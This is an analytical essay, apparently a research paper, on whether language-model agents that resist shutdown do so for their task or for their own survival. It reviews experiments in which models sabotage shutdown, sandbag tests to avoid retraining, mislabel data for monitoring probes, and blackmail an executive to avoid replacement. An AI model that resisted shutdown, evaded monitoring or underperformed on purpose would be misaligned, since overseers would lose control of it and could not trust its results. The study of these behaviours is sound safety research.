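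In one of their examples, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. There is no ginger ale in the fridge or pantry, and the nearby shop doesn't have the right brand, so the guest tries a café. The guest also searches the kitchen cabinet for the glass and then finds it by the sink. After each failure the guest tries another way of reaching the same goal, which matters because the drink is part of how the guest feels at ease among friends. Smoking can belong to a similar web of habits even though it damages the smoker's lungs. This answer works less well for people who knowingly die for a cause, because their deaths also end their habits.

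Language-model agents meet only some of the account's requirements. Barandiaran and Rama require an agent to compensate for disturbances and try alternatives, which many agents do when a command fails. But they also require failure to have consequences for the agent. If a robot just stops, or records that it has failed, they say it may be indifferent to the outcome. A deployed model's weights are the same after a failed run as after a successful one, and using a disposition doesn't strengthen it. Reinforcement learning did resemble the riverbed, because successful attempts made similar ones more likely. But a grader determined what counted as success, and the model's other habits didn't affect that.

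### Agency and anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that self-maintenance isn't enough for agency either. They distinguish four conditions that other authors often run together:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity of a system to regenerate the constraints that make it what it is.
- *Goal-directedness* is activity that tends to keep the system viable.
- *Agency* begins when such a system also anticipates, adjusting how it deals with its surroundings in the light of possible futures.
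- *Open-endedness* is the capacity to change the range of futures that are possible for it.

Their argument starts from the different speeds at which constraints act, decay and regenerate. A diagram of what depends on what leaves out these differences, which are part of how a living system works. They hold that closure, as it unfolds over time, produces a basic form of anticipation. A cell shows why this might be so, since it can't wait until all its enzymes have decayed before making new ones. They don't present the four conditions as stages that every system goes through in order, and they intend the framework to cover artificial systems as well as living ones.

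An agent in the maths task seems to have the anticipation but not the autonomy. It can predict that the next command will end the run and change its plan, but it doesn't regenerate what it runs on. It therefore wouldn't count as an agent on the main, biological route that López-Díaz and Gershenson describe. On the instrumental view, the same prediction is enough to explain the interference, provided the task matters more than permitting shutdown. But the prediction may concern only the unanswered problems. The case for self-preservation would be stronger if the agent also represented itself as the thing about to end.

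## The view that an agent must represent itself

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of spilt sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap, and eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He stopped and straightened the sack in his trolley.

Perry argues in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that nothing can replace the word "I" in explaining why he stopped. He had already believed that somebody was making a mess. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". Replacing "I" with "he" fails too. With mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he might have seen his own reflection, taken it for the other shopper and thought, correctly, "he is making a mess". He would then have sped up to catch that shopper instead of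 stopping.

An AI system could be in the same position. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, imagines one that knows certain systems should send their users regular updates, but doesn't know that it is one of them, and so sends none. Suppose an agent reads that deployment 4471 will end at noon. It is deployment 4471, but it thinks 4471 is another agent working on the same job, so it may plan to pick up the unfinished work at one o'clock. It will see that it has to act before noon only if it realises that it is 4471. The night watchman who guards a long calculation can restart the computer after the cleaner has gone, but the computer can't restart itself. So although "that process is me" adds nothing in the maths task, it can change an agent's decision in other cases.

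This is a good argument that some shutdown avoidance requires a self, but that self can be minimal. Perry says the shopper lacked a "locating belief", a belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is. In another of his examples, a lost hiker wrote the guidebook to the area and knows every trail, but he can't use this knowledge without knowing which lake is in front of him. Similarly, Ward distinguishes self-location from merely knowing facts about oneself, since a model could have learned the details of its architecture in training without knowing that they apply to it. In the terms used here, the agent needs a self-model, but not a living body, a past or a settled self-concept.

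A locating belief also does not require memory between runs. Perry distinguishes the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in that state. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will check their own trolley, although each has a belief about a different person. Likewise, a hundred copies of a model that read "you will be shut down" could be in the same state and respond in the same way. Their disposition to respond would come from the weights they share, but each response would be about the run that produced it.

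### A self with a past and commitments

A locating belief tells an agent which process is about to end, but not why it should mind that the process is its own. Yoshizawa and Kanai offer an account that could supply a reason, because it ties an agent's evaluations to a particular history and a particular future. Their functional self has four components:

- *Self-attribution* separates what belongs to the agent from what belongs to others or to hypothetical characters. Without it, the other three are only stored information.
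- *Autobiographical memory* holds events and actions that the agent treats as its own past. It can be incomplete or mistaken, but it has to affect later decisions.
- *A self-model and beliefs* cover the agent's abilities, limits, character and relations to others, and guide its predictions about itself. This is much more than a self-model in the minimal sense.
- *Goals and evaluations* include commitments that guide choices when no current instruction mentions them, even at a cost to other goals.

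Yoshizawa and Kanai count a component only if changing it alone changes later decisions, beyond any change in style or general competence. They also recognise that a simpler theory, which they call generic agency, might explain everything an agent does. On this theory, the agent plans and pursues goals for reasons, and it makes no difference which history it regards as its own.

One proposed test would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose an agent's memory records that it promised a user a translation. Experimenters edit the record so that another agent made the promise, but leave the goal of finishing the translation unchanged. Generic agency predicts that the agent will make the same choices as before, while the functional-self account predicts that choices tied to the promise will change. The experimenters would also vary the names and pronouns to check whether the agent was only reacting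 to a familiar word. Further tests would remove a memory, edit the agent's description of itself, or delete a burdensome commitment.

The promise test needs one more control. Moving the promise to another agent also makes it more likely that the other agent will do the translation. An agent that cared only about getting the translation done would then have less reason to do the work itself, so its choices could change without any functional self. To prevent this, both versions of the record should include a statement that nobody else will do the translation. Even then, the agent might be applying a general rule that whoever makes a promise should keep it, which requires only knowing which party it is. A positive result would therefore show that self-attribution affects the agent's choices, but not that the agent values its own continuation. Adding the same shutdown threat to both versions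 would at least show whether the agent is more likely to interfere with shutdown when the promise is its own.

Shutdown avoidance doesn't require all four components. Yoshizawa and Kanai expect many current agents with memory to pass the basic versions of these tests, but they say that a short run without memory or continuing goals shows only part of the profile. The maths task is such a run, and some models still interfered with shutdown.

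A functional self doesn't guarantee shutdown avoidance either, as Yoshizawa and Kanai point out, and they add that a strong refusal to be deleted doesn't prove that an agent has a self. If somebody has copied an agent's memories and commitments to another system where they still guide decisions, deleting the original need not frustrate any of the agent's interests, unless it is also committed to the original's survival. So an agent with a rich autobiography could have less reason to resist shutdown than one whose only goal is to answer five more maths problems.

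### A character who fears shutdown

On the role-play account, the self that an agent seems to protect belongs to a character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the fact that a language model continues text. A hidden prompt describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model produces what such an assistant would plausibly say. Most characters who say "I" in its training text are humans, who can be hurt and will die, and some are fictional AI systems that attack people to protect themselves. When a conversation starts to resemble one of these characters' stories, the model may continue it in the same way.

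Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's because it had a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat. The reason it gave is instrumental, since it would have to survive to serve them, although the statement sounds like fear of death.

Shanahan and colleagues warn against imagining the model as an actor who has studied a part in advance, and compare it instead to a player of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, so it may name a different object if we regenerate the reply that reveals it. In the same way, a range of characters is possible, and the conversation gradually rules some out. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) keeps this picture.

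What the character would try to preserve may be just as unsettled. Shanahan and colleagues list several possibilities: the hardware, the process serving all current users, the instance talking to this user, or a saved state that a later instance could restore. Each is a different self-concept, and all could fit the conversation so far.

The role-play account thus allows for a self-concept that belongs only to the character. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any beliefs or goals of its own. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) holds that a first-person report is about the system that produces it only if "I" refers to that system. According to the paper, models trained only to predict text are likely to fail this condition, because their "I" would refer to the speaker in the text, as Hamlet's "I" refers to Hamlet.

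But a character's self-concept can still cause shutdown avoidance. If the text so far portrays an assistant that wants to survive, the next tool request may be one that such an assistant would make, and the harness will carry it out. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a role. Their account therefore implies that a representation of a self can cause shutdown avoidance even if no self exists outside the story for the behaviour to preserve.

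Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before fine-tuning and said it was unclear how far their account applied afterwards. They cited evidence that some training on human feedback made models express more desire for self-preservation. Beckmann and Butlin report that many researchers now think the early role-play account gives personas too little weight. On the newer view, later training shapes a particular assistant persona, and the model predicts that persona's behaviour by default. Personas can also be surprisingly coherent. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code can adopt an "evil" persona in conversations unrelated to code. A persona that recurs across thousands of runs is a better candidate for a self than an improvised character, but what its "I" refers to is still an open question.

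### What counts as one agent

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider this question for legal purposes. A penalty deters an agent only if it falls on the thing whose goals produced the offence. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that we should count AI agents by finding sets of coherent goals, whatever hardware or files these involve.

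Whether an event is a shutdown then depends on what the agent is. If every running copy of Claude Opus 4.5 shares one set of goals, ending one conversation is not a shutdown the agent has reason to avoid, because the other copies will keep pursuing those goals. If each conversation has its own goals, taken from its user's request, ending it does shut down an agent. Arbel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights. The promise gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown only if the preserved model shares that agent's goals.

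Drawing these boundaries is hard in practice. In one of their scenarios, a Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, consults a model from another company and works with a group of cheaper ones. The copies and models may not all have the same goals. A simpler case is a switch to a different model partway through a conversation. Chalmers's virtual entity could survive the switch, but Beckmann and Butlin note that if the individual is one model running in one conversation, the switch ends one individual and starts another.

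Bostrom suggested that an agent's survival might be mainly a matter of its goals continuing. If so, protecting itself is nearly the same as protecting its projects. The exception is what Arbel and colleagues call an indexical goal, which is satisfied only if the agent achieves it personally. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. A model trained to be helpful might likewise have the goal of being the one that helps.

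An agent with such a goal has a reason to resist replacement even by a better system. In the decision inequality, p₁ and p₀ would be the chances that the agent itself finishes the task, so p₀ is zero if it will never run again, however good its successor is. The self term can also be zero, in which case the agent still needs to represent itself to avoid being replaced but places no value on its own survival once the task is complete.

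What an agent actually is may have little effect on what it does. If it takes itself to be a single conversation, it may resist the end of that conversation even if it is actually something larger. Experiments that train models to adopt particular self-concepts, such as Hao and Ho's, therefore bear directly on the cause of the behaviour.

### "The process running this task"

Critics of the self-representation view can accept the whole supermarket story and still deny that shutdown avoidance usually involves a thought about oneself. Their best support is Millikan (2021), *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*. Millikan agrees that people have a special way of thinking about themselves, directly connected to their ability to act, but argues that its usefulness comes from that connection and has nothing to do with the shifting reference of a word like "I".

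Millikan also suspects that most intentions don't represent their owner. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar lies in relation to the hive and the sun. No part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun, because the dance never gives directions from anywhere else. Similarly, someone's intentions guide only that person's actions, so the intentions needn't specify who is to act. For example, people think "and now to bed" without mentioning themselves.

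(The wider dispute continues. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* defends Perry against Cappelen and Dever, who called the entire topic an illusion, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that essential indexicals exist in the sense he meant.)

A language-model agent fits Millikan's description well, because its tool requests go only to its own harness. In the maths task, the description "the process running this task" is therefore enough to identify what will stop. Deployment 4471 is a harder case, but Millikan's account allows for it too, since an amnesiac can read the name "Ruth Millikan" without recognising it as her own. So both sides can accept that an agent sometimes has to locate itself. They disagree about whether the agent treats the process differently *because* the process is its own.

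All the agents in the table below would interfere with a shutdown that threatened an unfinished task nobody else would complete. They differ in other situations, provided that each correctly identifies the process under threat and has no disposition to accept shutdown that outweighs its goals.

| Situation | Only the task matters | The agent wants to finish the task itself | The agent also values its own continuation |
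|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good system will take over an unfinished task | allows shutdown | interferes | interferes |
| Shutdown comes after the task is complete | allows shutdown | allows shutdown | interferes |
| Shutdown threatens either this agent or another doing an equally important share of the work | protects both equally | favours itself | favours itself |
| An equally good system will take over, and the agent comes to regard that system as itself | allows shutdown | allows shutdown | allows shutdown |

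The first and third rows separate the idea of "the process running this task" from the idea that it matters to the agent that the process is its own. The second row separates wanting to finish the job personally from wanting to continue. In the last row, the task and the successor are the same as in the first, but a change in the agent's self-concept removes the interference.

A model playing a character who fears shutdown could behave exactly like the agent in the last column. Experimenters could look for role-play by replacing an ominous notice with a dull administrative one that has the same consequences. If the interference largely disappears, it probably depended on the ominous wording. They could also regenerate the agent's response many times from the same transcript. If the agent tries to protect its server in some runs and its saved conversation in others, it had no settled view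 of what it was when the notice arrived.

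## Whether avoidance disappears when the task conflict is removed

An agent in the maths task can't both finish every problem and allow the shutdown. Experimenters can remove this conflict by telling the agent which takes priority, or by asking it to stop only once the problems are done. If the agent was avoiding shutdown only to finish its task, either change should make the avoidance disappear.

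### Thirteen models and a list of problems

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They counted a run as resistance only if the model got past the shutdown and answered further problems. In runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted at rates of 88% to 95%.

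Thorstad reports that when the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It dropped to 2% when the message gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text developers can place before the user's message that is supposed to carry more authority. Models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. So a claim that a model resists shutdown "even when told not to" means little without the exact wording and position of the instruction.

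In an early round of these experiments, in 2025, the team also looked for signs of a wish to survive by adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown. All the models they tested with this warning resisted substantially more often. This could be a self term, but the warning also changes the task term. After an ordinary shutdown, somebody might restart the model and let it finish, whereas a model that never runs again can't finish this task or help with any other. The team also thought the models had probably inferred that the situation was fictional, in which case some may have been playing the part of an AI in danger.

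### Gemini 2.5 Pro under clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment by the company's interpretability team. In this version, the model collects the problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. The shutdown notice arrives with the third problem, so a model that complies loses the answers it has already worked out. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

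| What the model knew about shutdown | When the shutdown came | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | during the task | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | during the task | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown took precedence over every other instruction | during the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | during the task | 100% |
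| Nothing in advance | after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times in each of the last three conditions and found no resistance. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication, also found that putting shutdown first eliminated resistance in o4-mini. These are strong results, but no resistance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and none in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

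Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the other 93% were not all sabotage. Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including a brief look around the file system. Often the model tried to submit its answers early or save its results, which is closer to finishing its work than to resisting shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues would have counted none of this unless the model also got past the shutdown, so the 93% is not comparable to their 88% to 95%.

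Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from Gemini being told how to comply, rather than from a change in what it prioritized. Gemini sometimes made no tool request at all, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted that as non-compliance. The improved instructions told it to keep requesting problems, as well as what took precedence.

Gemini's written reasoning often suggested that it suspected a test. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, the share rose to 89%, but of a much smaller number of runs. By my arithmetic, there were about 620 non-compliant runs without any such suspicion before the warning and fewer than 20 after it. The warning thus removed nearly all the non-compliance except where the model seemed to be treating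 the shutdown as a puzzle. (Another copy of Gemini did the classifying, and people checked a sample.)

### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Google DeepMind concludes that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model both to provide answers and to comply with shutdown, and it was unclear which mattered more. In every non-compliant run with a warning, the model's reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress.

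A reader objected that the warning wasn't really ambiguous. If someone tells you to take a maths quiz, and to let go of your pen if anybody tries to take it, you don't hide the pen. The reply was that an escape room is a better comparison. A player told that picking up a key will end the game early may reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game. The maths problems were very easy and the shutdown was sudden and dramatic, so a model could draw the same conclusion.

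I think this is a plausible account of many of Gemini's runs, but it doesn't fully explain the wider results. Schlatter's team found that harder problems made almost no difference, which is surprising if models saw through the set-up because the problems were easy. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why moving the same sentence to the system prompt made models less likely to obey it, or why Grok 4 still resisted in two-thirds of runs after the user had said that the shutdown should go ahead even if that meant not finishing the task. When Google DeepMind tried the clarified prompts from Schlatter's team in its own set-up, they worked less well than its own prompts, so two instructions that are both clear to a human reader can still have quite different effects on a model.

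In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya propose a general test for the ambiguity explanation. If clarifying the priorities eliminates a behaviour, unclear instructions probably caused it. They applied the test to a case in which a model reads that further training will remove some of its abilities if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in about 60% of runs and o3 in about 32%. After changes meant to clarify what the user wanted, the rates fell to about 4% for R1 and zero for o3.

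This test can be misleading, because a clarification may change more than the model's understanding. In the arithmetic case, one change moved the threat into a log of past edits, with a note that models wouldn't see it. That clarified the user's wishes but also made the threat less prominent. In the maths task, giving shutdown priority settles a conflict between instructions, but it also gives the model a stronger reason to obey. A model that complies only after this change may have understood the original instructions.

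### Cancelling the task, or making interference useless

Experimenters can also shrink the task term without waiting for the task to be completed. They can cancel the task, which should bring its weight close to zero, or design the experiment so that interfering with shutdown doesn't help the system complete the task.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used six kinds of shutdown request, including a cancellation. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request into each and looked at what the model did next. They tested seven recent models on two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. The table gives the percentage of responses in which a model refused, postponed the shutdown or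 carried on working.

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requesting team has cancelled the task | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Stop now | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| A production failure needs the resources | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| A shutdown signal has gone out | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| The budget is nearly used up | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

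The cancellation message produced the least non-compliance in all three settings, even though it was the only message that didn't tell the model to stop. We would expect this if models keep going for the sake of the task. The evidence is modest, because the messages differ in several ways and some of the gaps are tiny. In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, the emergency halt message produced the least non-compliance.

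The rates were low overall but varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% in any setting. Some models checked the signature, which confirmed that the request was genuine, and still didn't stop. Kimi K3 requested a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. The risk of losing finished work was also Gemini's reason in the maths task. However, Biyani and colleagues measured whether models stopped when asked, not whether they would tamper with a shutdown mechanism. A model that issues the next programming command may not be protecting its own process. In about half of the SWE-bench failures, the model's output included no reason for continuing.

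Doubt about who sent the request also caused avoidance. Fable 5's avoidance rate on Terminal-Bench was 23% when it couldn't check the request's signature and zero when it could. This isn't necessarily a fault, because anybody could switch off a model that obeys every message about shutdown. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in data files, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

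In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether models take a shortcut less often when it doesn't help with their task. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In some tasks the shortcut meant disabling shutdown controls, and in others it meant something like taking another team's budget. Among versions that permitted the shortcut, the rate of taking it was 7.6 percentage points lower when it no longer helped with the task. Because the shortcut was permitted in all of these versions, the comparison comes close to changing only whether it helped.

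The task's effect also grows when only the shortcut will work. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, models took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. Language that presented the situation as existential made almost no difference. The results combine all seven tasks, and two Gemini models account for two-thirds of the cases, so they are better evidence about shortcuts in general than about shutdown. They still fit the instrumental view well, because the models' behaviour depended much more on what the shortcut would achieve than on how dramatic the situation sounded.

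### Nanda and Habryka

The Google DeepMind results started an argument about what shutdown avoidance in the maths task shows. Neel Nanda, who worked on the experiment with Senthooran Rajamanoharan, distinguishes two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, shutdown happens to be an obstacle to the model's current task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. Nanda holds that instruction-following and narrow reasoning fully explain the results. General self-preservation might also exist, but the maths task gives no additional evidence for it.

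Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, rejects the distinction. He argues that instrumental convergence is simply narrow reasoning that recurs from task to task. On his view, a model that works out that shutdown would leave its maths problems unanswered is following the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. If it allows shutdown when told to put that first, this shows only that it currently gives more weight to instructions, not that it never reasoned this way.

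Habryka adds that this needs no lasting goal or identity, because a model with a different goal in each conversation could reach the same conclusion every time. This is a good account of how a stateless model could appear to have a survival instinct.

Nanda finds this clearer but thinks it matters a lot where the goal comes from. If developers can set a model's goal in each conversation, they can also set limits on it, such as never doing anything its creators would object to if they understood it. Nanda is much more worried about a model with a lasting goal of its own, because an instruction might not override that goal. Habryka doubts that such limits will work for long. An instruction about shutdown may stop a model from interfering with shutdown, but not from taking other unwelcome actions that are useful for its goal, and Habryka expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning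 that leads to such actions. Even Nanda didn't expect the avoidance to disappear if the model were given only a general instruction to follow the user's intent, since that intent is unclear in such an odd situation.

Nanda and Habryka disagree less about the cause of the behaviour than their exchange suggests. Both explain the resistance in the maths task without referring to a self, and so do the original experimenters, who say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive. Nanda uses "general" to mean an inclination that a model brings to every situation, while Habryka uses it to mean a pattern of reasoning that applies to almost any goal. Habryka's argument leaves less need for a self, because it explains even widespread shutdown avoidance by tasks alone. The experiments can't establish what to expect from other models, because they tested one kind of task with goals that users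 had supplied.

### Thorstad's reading

Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about treating the maths task as evidence that future AI systems would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. No model in the experiment was doing significant harm. The experiment was one study of one task. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which researchers already regarded as unusually risky, and the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Finally, the behaviour disappeared in the models Google DeepMind tested when it made the instructions clearer.

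These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from how models behave while solving maths problems. But the point about Grok 4 applies only to runs with an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs. Thorstad's own explanation, that these models had a task and no reason to think anyone wanted it abandoned, fits those runs well.

I am less convinced by Thorstad's reading of the runs in which a newer model was to replace Gemini. Thorstad counts them as cases where the models learned the reason for the shutdown, and concludes from them that models comply when both a request and its reasons are clear. Google DeepMind included the replacement as a threat, to bring out any survival drive. The replacement could have been both a reason and a threat. News of a wipe gives a model with a self term more reason to resist, while a sensible reason for the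 shutdown makes a model more willing to permit it. The successor might also finish the task, which would lower the task term. If these effects cancelled out, compliance would stay at 100% even in a model that placed some value on continuing.

### What obedience leaves open

The most informative result comes from the control in which the shutdown followed the task. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run, under the same instructions that had led Gemini to hesitate in 93% of runs when work remained. If the models gave about as much weight to permitting shutdown in both situations, the unfinished task was necessary for the non-compliance, and any weight they gave to their own survival was too small to cause it alone.

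An agent may still have a self term even if it is too small to cause avoidance by itself. Suppose that during a task, an agent has a task term of 8 and a self term of 4, and the weight on permitting shutdown is 5. The agent interferes because 12 is more than 5. If the user then says that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, the weight on permitting it might rise to 15, and the agent complies. After the task, the task term is zero, so the agent complies even without that instruction because 4 is less than 5. An agent with no self term would do the same in all three situations. Clear instructions are therefore a poor way to measure a self term, even though they are good at stopping interference, because they raise the weight that the task and self terms must exceed.

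The difference in baseline compliance may also explain why the warning that a model would never run again increased resistance in one experiment, while the threat of a wipe had no effect in the other. Schlatter's team added the warning to instructions that some models were already disobeying, so a small extra reason to stay on could lead to resistance in more runs. Google DeepMind added its threat where compliance was already complete, so a small extra reason would not have shown up in the results. The extra reason wasn't necessarily a self term, because the warning also raised the task term and invited role-play.

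Google DeepMind never threatened the agent with a wipe after it had finished the task, when neither unfinished work nor an instruction to put shutdown first could have hidden the threat's effect. In an even more sensitive test, experimenters would tell the agent, once it had finished, that it could stay on or stop and that nobody minded which. The weight on permitting shutdown would then be close to zero, so even a small self term should make the agent prefer to stay on. The experimenters would still have to make sure the agent wasn't staying on in case more work arrived.

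Removing the task conflict did not eliminate shutdown avoidance in at least one experiment. A comment under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* cites an Anthropic test in which a model learns that a company is about to replace it and can blackmail an executive. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared their goals. If they had believed this, the task should have given them almost no reason to avoid replacement. But some doubted that the new system really shared their goals, and others reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company because they had served it well. A few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

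The agents' stated reasons are also mixed in Zhang and colleagues' more recent scenarios. Of the episodes with self-preservation, the agents cited their own fate in 37% and the task in 30%.

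## Whether avoidance depends on the agent's own fate

A shutdown in the middle of a task threatens both the agent and its work, so an agent that resists could be protecting either. In the maths task, Google DeepMind separated the two by letting the agent finish first. Experimenters can also keep the decision the same but vary whether it harms the agent or something else. If an agent resists a step that would delete it, but takes the same step when something else would be deleted, its own fate affects what it does.

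Zhang and colleagues built four pairs of scenarios on this principle for SurvAIval, the benchmark in which 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In a typical scenario, a simulated person raises a problem, and the agent learns through its tools that solving it will leave the agent worse off. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report a fault in its own dose checks, and the report will lead to its deactivation. The person then leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more.

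A language model rates each episode from 0, if the agent promptly does what is needed, to 3, if it refuses or prevents the outcome. Any rating above 0 counts as self-preservation, even if the agent protests and then complies, but 85% of the self-preservation episodes were rated 2 or 3. The log of the agent's tool use is also checked with fixed rules to see whether the necessary step happened. It did not happen in 70% of the self-preservation episodes.

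### The same decision at somebody else's expense

The table gives the share of episodes in which agents mislabelled transcripts, deliberately gave wrong answers, bent the rule to save a service, or kept a memory they should have deleted.

| Decision | One version | Rate | The other version | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts to train a probe that detects deception | The probe will monitor the agent | 21% | The probe will monitor a peer agent or a human employee | 7% |
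| Taking a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's replacement and the deletion of its weights | 24% | The score has no consequences | 5% |
| Choosing which services survive a cost cut | The rule would remove the agent | 51% | The rule would remove an ordinary tool | 64% |
| Uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | The memory holds no irreplaceable notes | 10% | The memory holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes | 54% |

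The transcripts are the clearest evidence that an agent's own fate matters. In every version someone will be monitored, but agents mislabel three times as often when they are the ones who will be monitored. To respond this way, an agent must connect the probe with itself, which requires at least a minimal self-model. But nothing in this scenario ends the agent. It might resist monitoring only because it expects a monitor to interfere with its later work. In that case, the self term in the decision inequality could still be zero.

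The knowledge test does threaten deletion, but its control is weaker because the score in the second version has no consequences for anyone. The gap between 24% and 5% shows that agents respond to the threat, but not that they respond because the threat is to them. Testing that would require a version in which a high score led to the deletion of some other model.

In the cost cut, agents broke the rule at least as often when it would have removed an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would have removed them (51%), so their rule-breaking didn't depend on the service being themselves. The difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they care more about the tool. Without the tool version for comparison, the 51% would look like strong evidence of self-preservation.

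In the last pair, the agent's own fate is the same in both versions, and the clinic's notes alone raise the avoidance rate from 10% to 54%. At the lower rate, agents went through with uninstalling themselves and deleting their memory in nine episodes out of ten, though this is about as clear an end as an agent could face.

### Two kinds of reason

Twelve of SurvAIval's scenarios come with variants that each relax one of eight pressures on the agent. Two of these variants correspond roughly to the two terms on the left of the decision inequality. One replaces permanent deletion with a restricted mode, which should mainly reduce the self term. In the other, the work is covered without the agent, whereas the original gives about a 30% chance that a fallback will cover it. This change raises p₀ and shrinks the task term.

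| Scenario | Agent blocks the necessary step | Agent resists and cites its own fate | Agent resists and cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pressures high | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of permanent deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work gets done without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |

Each change reduces one kind of resistance but not the other. This is hard to explain if all the resistance comes from the task, or if the reasons agents give are unrelated to their behavior. Agents also blocked the step half as often once deletion was ruled out, so the change affected what they did as well as what they talked about, even if they mentioned deletion only because the scenario did.

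When the scenario added that a better successor was already licensed, the rate of blocking fell by only five points, which is not a significant change. This is hard for the instrumental view to explain, because a better successor should remove any task-related reason to stay. However, the rest of the scenario still put the chance of the work getting done without the agent at only 30%, so the agents had conflicting information about p₀.

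The averages also hide large differences between models. Replacing deletion with restriction cut blocking by 39 points in Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate of self-preservation, barely changed when any of the eight pressures was reduced. Different models may be protecting different things.

For three models, Zhang and colleagues could compare the reasons the model gave the person with its written thinking. In 35 of the 79 episodes in which gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation, its thinking was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of them. Counts of stated reasons may therefore understate concern with the agent's own fate. Thinking about survival doesn't always lead to resistance. Kimi K3 mentioned its own survival in 97% of episodes but resisted in 29%, and when it did resist, its thinking was mostly about the users who depended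 on it.

### Caution about losing things for good

A careful assistant should hesitate before any irreversible deletion. A system administrator who finds the only copy of some clinic notes on a disk will pause before wiping it, and nobody would call this self-preservation. Such caution lowers c, the weight on permitting the step in the decision inequality, regardless of what the step would destroy.

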